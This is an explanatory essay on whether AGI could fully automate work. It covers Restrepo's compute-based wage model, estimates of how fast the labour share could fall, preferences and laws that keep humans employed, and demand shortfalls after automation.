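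This is consistent with comparative advantage, even though the usual lesson is that each side should specialise. In the textbook case of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise, and a large enough country makes both. In his slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo asks what good it would be to have plenty of bread and no wine.

A small example shows what happens to wages. A crate of vegetables takes an hour of work to grow and an hour to deliver, and ten people can each work for an hour. Replacing an hour of human work takes two units of compute in growing and eight in delivery.

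| | Compute | Crates | Pay per person, in crates | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Machines can only grow | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| Machines can do both | 1,000 | 108 | 0.8 | 7.4% |
| Machines can do both | 10,000 | 1,008 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Machines can do both | 100,000 | 10,008 | 0.8 | 0.08% |

While machines can grow vegetables but not deliver them, output depends on how much people can deliver. There is more compute than anyone can use, so its price is zero and workers receive all the income. Once machines can also deliver, growing and delivering a crate takes ten units of compute. A person who delivers for an hour frees eight units, enough to produce 0.8 of a crate. Her hourly wage is 0.8 of a crate, because an employer who had to pay more would use a machine, and one who offered less would lose her to a competitor. She delivers rather than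 grows vegetables because an hour of growing would free only two units.

The general formula is:

Y = A × (Q + C)

Y is output, A is what one unit of compute adds to output, and Q is all the compute in the economy. C is the compute it would take to replace every worker at the task where that worker saves the most compute. In the third row, 0.1 × (1,000 + 80) gives 108 crates. After full automation, people and machines no longer make each other more productive. Their contributions add up, and a worker's wage is A times the compute that would replace her. In Restrepo's model, A falls as compute accumulates and then levels off above zero, so pay doesn't vanish, but contrary to what Smith expects, it doesn't rise with the value of compute either.

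### Why some work is never automated

The formula so far covers an economy in which all work is a bottleneck. Suppose there is also a musician, and it would take 50 units of compute to replace an hour of her playing. Those 50 units could make five crates of vegetables. If listeners pay her three crates an hour, owners of compute will do better making vegetables than competing with her, so she can keep her job indefinitely, however capable the machines are.

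However, she could earn at most five crates an hour. If richer listeners would pay more, owners would start using compute for music, and the extra supply would hold the price at five. That limit would be the same whether the economy made ten thousand crates or ten million. Restrepo's conclusion that firms may never automate some work is therefore consistent with his conclusion that the labour share still goes to zero.

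Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but he raises this only as a possibility. If every kind of work turned out to be a bottleneck, machines would do some of each.

Restrepo also proves that average pay can't fall below its level before machines. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so employers have to offer at least that much. In the example, people earn 0.8 crates with full automation and earned 0.5 without machines. But they earned a whole crate when machines could do only half the work. In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly argue that today's economy is already partly automated and that workers may lose from the remaining steps. Restrepo's proof fails if the zone needs land or energy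 that the owners of machines want. He acknowledges this but expects AGI to expand the supply of both.

Wages during the transition to full automation depend on how much compute is available. If compute is plentiful and a new algorithm lets machines do the last of a worker's tasks, her pay drops at once. If compute is scarce, machines take over gradually and total pay rises during the transition.

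Pay can also keep rising after full automation if machines do research. In that version of the model, technology multiplies the output of both people and machines:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% and technology by 10%. The formula implies that wages grow by 10% too. The labour share still goes to zero, because output grows faster than wages.

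### How soon the labour share would have to fall

Since people can't earn more than the value of the compute that would replace them, the formula sets a limit:

labour share ≤ C ÷ (Q + C)

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. He writes that computing is on its way to exceeding human brainpower by orders of magnitude, but on these figures all the computers together now match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The world's 3.6 billion workers have a combined capacity of at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations a second, so the upper limit on the labour share is above 99.99%, which is too high to matter in practice.

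His figure for computers comes from early 2023. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Each H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. At that rate, the total would reach the equivalent of 52 million H100s by the end of 2026, or about 10²³ operations a second. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies about 44 million in July, though that figure includes data centres still under construction.

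The table shows what this means for different values of the compute needed to replace one worker. The last two columns give the years until the limit reaches 10%. The faster pace is Li's, a doubling every 8.7 months, and the slower is a doubling every 2.7 years, as in Restrepo's figures for 1980 to 2007.

| Operations a second to replace one worker | Limit on labour share today | Doublings until the limit is 10% | Years, faster pace | Years, slower pace |
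|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 26% | 1.7 | 1 | 5 |
| 10¹⁵ | 97% | 8.3 | 6 | 23 |
| 10¹⁶ | 99.7% | 11.7 | 8 | 32 |
| 10¹⁸ | 99.997% | 18.3 | 13 | 50 |

The faster pace probably can't last that long. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, and estimates that chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Even so, 11.7 doublings at the faster pace would raise yearly spending to about $350 trillion, nearly three times the world's current income. Replacing every worker would also take more energy than the world now uses for all purposes, since at the H100's efficiency, replacing one worker at 10¹⁶ operations a second takes about seven kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads.

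Better algorithms could have the same effect as more chips, because halving the compute needed to replace a worker lowers the limit as much as doubling the world's compute. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. That is more than 14 doublings, though the estimate covers the compute needed to train a model, not to use one for a job. They expect algorithms to reach theoretical limits eventually, and note that yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2015–2018.

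The labour share depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. The first row of the table uses the top of the range that Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives for a language model doing reasoning tasks. If every worker took that little computing power to replace, machines could push the labour share below 10% within a few years. For robots doing delicate work with their hands, Bara puts the requirement at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. People would move to the work that takes the most computing power to automate, so the later rows are probably a better guide.

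These limits apply only once machines can do all the bottleneck work. In an Empiricrafting discussion of Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin expect the labour share to stay above zero for centuries. They may well be right, but a share of 0.3% would fit that forecast and still count as near-full automation.

### If machines never master some physical work

Labour's share of income need not fall to zero if people are still needed for some of the work that limits output. Bara assumes that no amount of compute can replace people in certain physical tasks, and that physical work always receives a fixed part of total spending. If that part is half and only people can do the work, workers receive half of all income however much compute the economy has. If physical and mental work are harder to substitute for each other than he assumes, labour's share could approach 100%, as it does in Jones and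 Tonetti's case where people must always do 3% of tasks.

Bara says that limits on energy or reaction time might make some tasks impossible for robots. But people do those tasks on a few hundred watts and with slow nerves, so they are physically possible. The cost of replacing people is more plausibly very high but finite, and Bara accepts that the labour share then eventually goes to zero.

In his numerical example, compute grows by 22% a year and machines take over physical work after about 92 years. The example appears to confuse seconds with years, because it starts with 10²² operations a year, while he estimates that the world's AI computers can do that many in a second. Correcting this shortens the wait to about six years. The example also has only half a million full-time workers. Raising that to 3.6 billion, each working 2,000 hours a year, lengthens the corrected wait to about 50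 years.

### If there is always a harder task

Machines might also keep mastering harder tasks without ever being able to do all of them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. If there is a most complex task, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse to what a machine earns for the same work. If there is no upper limit, wages can rise forever provided there are enough very complex tasks. If there are too few, wages eventually collapse even though people still have tasks that no machine can do.

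Whether people earn more than machines also depends on how many machines there are. Suppose a country has 100 workers and 100 equally important tasks, and machines can do 90 of the tasks, each doing as much work as a person. With 900 machines, the country can put ten machines on each of those 90 tasks and ten people on each of the other ten. If it has more than 900, people are in short supply and earn more than machines do. If it has fewer, some people have to do work that machines also do, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns. If machines become able to do nine more tasks, the country needs more than 9,900 of them to keep people in short supply.

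Wages could collapse long before full automation if AI learned most office work faster than the country could build machines. Wages could recover later as machines accumulated, as in one case that Korinek and Suh simulate. The two also simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. Output then grows about ten times as fast as it would on past trends, but wages collapse as automation nears completion. Smith, who recommends their paper, emphasises that the collapse is only partial, because people still earn what a machine would.

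The human brain's finite capacity is a strong reason to think that human work has a maximum complexity. The case without an upper limit therefore describes a long transition better than a permanent state, unless societies reserve some tasks for people.

### If new tasks keep appearing

All these models start with a fixed list of tasks, but in real economies people keep inventing new ones. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that these new tasks are why two centuries of automation have not left people without work. When machines take over tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines, and firms have more reason to invent new work for people. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Smith's examples are digital media marketing and dance therapy,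 neither of which was a job in 1950.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old steps. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result she wants, writes a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People could do all of this before AI existed. Weavers displaced by the power loom could move to jobs the loom couldn't do, but a machine that can do every step of a new job could take that job on the day it appears.

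A machine that can do each step of a job can still fail at the whole job. If it gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, it completes the sequence without an error only about 60% of the time. There are also few records of new work for a machine to learn from. People might therefore do most new tasks first, as they have in the past.

How much work new tasks provide for people depends on how long machines take to learn them. Suppose 2% of all work each year is new. People will always have about 10% of the work if machines need five years to learn a new task, and about 1% if they need six months. If machines can do new tasks from the start, as in the case Growiec raised, inventing more tasks creates no lasting work for people, except where customers want a human to do them.

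## Demand for human work and for what machines make

Customers sometimes want a human even when a machine could do the job. Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making and ran its shops with fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses this case to introduce the "relational sector", the goods and services that are worth more because a person provides them. He includes the work of teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy, artists and performers. Imas has since become Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, according to The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026).

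Starbucks is weak evidence on its own, because the company changed several things at once. Its chief executive also credited ceramic cups and better seats.

### What buyers pay for a person

A fair test of whether buyers prefer human work keeps quality equal, changes only who or what made the product, and has buyers spend real money. *Valuing AI Art* (2024) describes a plan for one such experiment. Researchers would first look for pictures that people can't identify as human-made or AI-made, then auction them.

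People don't always pay what they say they would, so it matters whether a study uses real money. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people part of a short story and told some of them that an AI had written it. Those readers rated the story lower, as people usually do in the many similar experiments that *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews. But they gave up just as much of their pay from the study to read the ending as the other readers did. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) reports that 40% of participants nevertheless said they would pay less for AI writing.

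*Creative destruction* (2026) describes a test with games designed by people or by AI. Buyers who didn't know who had designed each game valued the AI games 6.8 cents more on average, and buyers who knew valued them 6.0 cents more. The preference for human designers was therefore worth about 0.8 cents, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Stories and games are easy to copy, and the buyer never meets the maker. Imas and Graelin Mandel found a larger effect when people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but an AI-made print by only 21%, apparently because people assume an AI could always make another. If both prints would sell for $100 in a large edition, the only copy would sell for $144 if a human made it and $121 if an AI did.

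Even a real premium for human work keeps a person employed only if it covers the difference in price. Suppose a lesson costs $60 from a teacher and $40 from an equally good machine. A pupil who would pay $25 extra for a human hires the teacher. If the machine's price drops to $1, the pupil would have to be willing to pay $59 extra. As machines get cheaper, the premium has to cover nearly all of the teacher's pay.

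### How much spending is at stake

The narrowest estimate covers only arts, entertainment and recreation. Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), puts these industries at 1.1% of American GDP and their wages at less than 0.6%. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs, about 30% of the total, in a much wider group that includes education, care and hospitality. If those jobs paid average wages, they would account for roughly a sixth of national income at today's labour share.

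A sixth is probably too high, because many of these jobs pay less than average and customers never meet some of the people who do them, such as a hospital's billing clerks. If buyers insisted on a person for only a tenth of this work, that tenth would come to less than 2% of income. Any of these figures would rule out strict full automation if the preference lasted, but only the larger ones would be a serious problem for near-full automation.

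Imas expects the relational sector to grow as people get richer. He cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes more than 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then services to rising incomes. Most of the rest came from changes in relative prices.

Trammell shows how far this could go with a simple formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

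K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can give the consumer up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one, so the consumer has no strong preference for human services. If L stays at 1 because the number of people is fixed, people receive 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. Their share gets this high because the consumer by then has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

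Trammell doubts this will happen, because the formula allows only for more of the same goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually earn nearly all income, once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, but people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as other companies brought out new drinks. AI could invent new products much faster.

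People's limited time also limits demand for human performers. An hour spent at a concert can't be spent on anything else, so if machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might turn down a concert by human performers even if it were free.

Imas replies that he predicts only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that the labour share will be stable. He points out that today's billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and food. Trammell answers that their spending is a poor guide to what everyone will buy when everyone is that rich, because there will be new things to buy. The history of live performance supports Trammell. The growth of teaching and nursing is not clear evidence for Imas, because no machine could do those jobs and customers therefore had none to refuse.

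### Whether a better machine can make up for the human touch

Restrepo argues that high enough quality can outweigh any preference for human workers. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, the preference for human workers only raises the amount of compute needed to replace them.

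Thompson and colleagues object that compute can't replace athletes, because spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. Chess supports this objection, since people still pay more to watch humans even though computers have played better than the world champion since the late 1990s. Religious office can be even more resistant to automation, since a church may hold that only an ordained person can perform a sacrament.

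These arguments concern different kinds of work. A patient mainly wants to get better, while a football fan wants to watch people play. Researchers could find out which kind a job is by offering buyers a series of better and better machines, always saying that they are machines, and seeing whether the buyers switch. The results for therapy, nursing and teaching would matter most because these jobs employ so many people. Thompson and colleagues accept that the economy could grow without automating athletes, even if athletes keep their jobs forever.

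### Rules that require a person

Laws can keep people in work regardless of what customers prefer. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, so Restrepo's ideal therapist would be illegal there. Other rules have loosened. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist reading them. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor, once doctors have reviewed its early cases.

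Liability protects doctors' work much as a licence does, because a hospital may want a doctor to take responsibility even where the law doesn't require one. But this protection weakens once a machine has a long enough record for an insurer to price the risk of its mistakes. The makers of both medical systems took out malpractice insurance.

A rule requiring human work can also remain in force while most of the jobs disappear. Suppose the law requires a pharmacist to approve every prescription. At three minutes each, a pharmacist approves 160 in an eight-hour shift. If software does the checking and the pharmacist spends ten seconds on each, the number rises to 2,880, and the country needs one-eighteenth as many pharmacists for this work. A rule that sets the number of staff protects more jobs than one that requires a pharmacist's approval.

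Union contracts often set the number of staff. After a three-day strike in October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a contract that bans fully automated port equipment until 2030. It allows partly automated cranes if employers also add workers. Dockworkers have a strong bargaining position because a strike stops trade immediately, but they have to renegotiate the contract when it ends.

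Earlier agreements of this kind lasted for years and then ended, often in return for money. In the 1960s New York dockworkers accepted containers and smaller crews in exchange for a guaranteed annual income. Their number fell from more than 30,000 in the 1950s to a few thousand. American railways agreed in 1937 to keep firemen, who had tended the boilers of steam engines, on diesel locomotives. In 1963 an arbitration board allowed the railways to eliminate most of those jobs. London printers lost their jobs more suddenly in 1986, when Rupert Murdoch dismissed about 5,500 of them and moved his newspapers to a new plant. Upchurch and Moore describe the night-time picketing that failed to stop him.

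Some rules last much longer. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949 and has kept the ban, while Oregon's lasted from 1951 to 2023. Petrol stations can't move to another state, and the attendant adds only a few cents to the price of a gallon, so neither owners nor customers have much reason to fight the rule. A port that pays for unnecessary workers, by contrast, can lose cargo to ports in other countries. Rules are therefore most likely to preserve work that is local and cheap, and voters could keep such work for as long as they wanted.

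### An island with idle machines

Full automation might also fail because too few people buy what the machines make. Imas gives the example of an island with 100 workers and ten owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to coconuts, and their wages buy more fish than before. Then machines take over coconuts too, and the workers earn nothing. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, a total of 200 items. The machines could produce 10,000, so most of the machines stand idle.

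His numerical example has a national income of 100, of which workers receive 60% and owners 40%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so on average people spend 62 cents. Everyone together also spends 38 whatever their income. If firms produce only what people buy, then:

income = fixed spending ÷ (1 − average share of each extra dollar spent)

Income is then 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. After automation, workers receive only 5% of income, and average spending per dollar of income falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise fixed spending to 40, but income drops to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52. The economy shrinks by almost half even though it could produce far more. Fixed spending would have had to double to keep income at 100.

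### Whether profit needs workers

An older version of this objection comes from Marxist economics. The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel wrote in *Late Capitalism* (1972) that capitalism "is incompatible with fully automated production". In Marx's theory, only labour creates new value, and a machine passes on the value of what went into making it. Profit comes from the part of that new value that workers don't receive as wages, so there would be no profit without workers.

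Morris-Suzuki (1984), in *Robots and Capitalism*, accepted the theory but noticed that it didn't seem to fit Japan. Japan had about 3,000 robots in 1978 and over 19,000 in 1982, yet companies' profit rates stayed between 5% and 6%. She suggested that profit now came from the people who designed software and new products, so companies had to keep innovating. She expected machines to take over that work too, so the shift to design work would only postpone Mandel's limit.

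Steedman's reply, also titled *Robots and Capitalism*, showed that profit doesn't need labour. He imagined an economy that makes software, hardware and one consumer good. Each year it uses up five units of software and eight of hardware, replaces them, and has one unit of the consumer good left over.

| | One worker, who receives half of the consumer good | No workers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the software and hardware, in units of the consumer good | 3.75 | 3.15 |
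| Profit, in units of the consumer good | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rate of profit | 13.3% | 31.7% |

Without the worker, the owners keep the whole surplus and their rate of profit more than doubles. In a message to a mailing list, the Marxist philosopher Chris Arthur (1998) accepted the numbers but said that the owners' income would be "quasi rents" rather than profit. Quasi-rent is income from temporarily scarce equipment. *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* similarly argues that such an economy could still produce a physical surplus but would no longer be capitalist. Neither argument is a reason to think the machines would stop.

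However, Steedman's example assumes that somebody wants the leftover unit. It therefore answers Mandel but not the problem on the island, where the owners have no use for more.

### When each firm's saving is every firm's loss

Demand could weaken long before full automation. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, model an economy in which workers spend all their wages and owners save part of their income because they like being wealthy. Machines do a share J of the tasks, and owners receive the same share of income. If the central bank keeps the interest rate, after inflation, fixed:

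output after automation ÷ output before = J before ÷ J after

In their example, J rises from 40% to 43%. The economy could eventually produce 10% more, but actual output falls by 7%, from 100 to 93. Owners still receive 40, while workers' income drops from 60 to 53.

Each firm still has a reason to automate. If a firm lowered its price by 5% by replacing workers, and the rest of the economy stayed the same, it would sell about 5% more. But if many firms did this and total spending fell by 7%, the firm would sell about 2% less than before. A firm that refused to automate would lose even more sales. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity", though they stress that they aren't predicting a slump.

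### What could replace the workers' spending

Owners might find new things to want. Imas mentions air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, which earlier generations never imagined, and thinks AI could offer longer lives or virtual worlds. He also thinks people competing for status are hard to satisfy. In his experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not get it.

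Owners could also invest what they don't spend, since investment creates demand just as consumption does. In a version of Imas's example that includes investment, it would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a slump, which he considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects. But machines that can build more machines might provide those projects, as in the earlier example of an economy that grew quickly by investing over half its output. The owners wouldn't need to want more consumer goods either, since Trammell points out that two people competing to own the most capital could be enough to sustain investment.

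If owners don't invest enough, the central bank can lower interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, this turns the slump into a boom, and output eventually rises by the full 10%. Prices rise faster at first, though, because machines reduce the demand for workers and real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed. The interest rate needed for full employment later falls. If it drops below zero, the central bank may be unable to cut its own rate that far, in which case the slump returns.

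Economists disagree about whether rates would get that low. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, rates rise sharply instead, which would leave plenty of room for cuts. The difference depends largely on how long new machines stay a profitable investment.

Government transfers are the most direct solution. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies funded by a tax on owners, but these would not help once nobody had a job. Imas prefers a public fund that owns a share of the machines and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does with its oil wealth. In his numerical example, people who spend like workers would need 57% of income to keep the total at 100. Wages would provide 5%, so the fund would have to pay out a little over half of all income from capital.

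Such large transfers shouldn't slow the building of new machines when there is a shortage of buyers, because owners are then saving more than anyone wants to invest, and some of that money can go to people who will spend it. If saving is scarce instead, the machines are already busy and the economy doesn't lack demand.

### Who owns the machines

The island example shows that full automation can be wasteful and cruel, but not that it is impossible. Nobody on the island has a paid job, and machines make everything that anyone can afford. However, if the displaced workers can still reach the sea and the trees, they will probably start fishing for themselves and trading with one another. Paid human work would then return, and strict full automation would fail because the workers were too poor to buy what the machines make.

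If all 110 islanders owned equal shares of the machines and wanted as much as the owners do, they would buy 2,200 fish and coconuts instead of 200. The machines could easily supply that many, and the original owners would still have all they want to eat.
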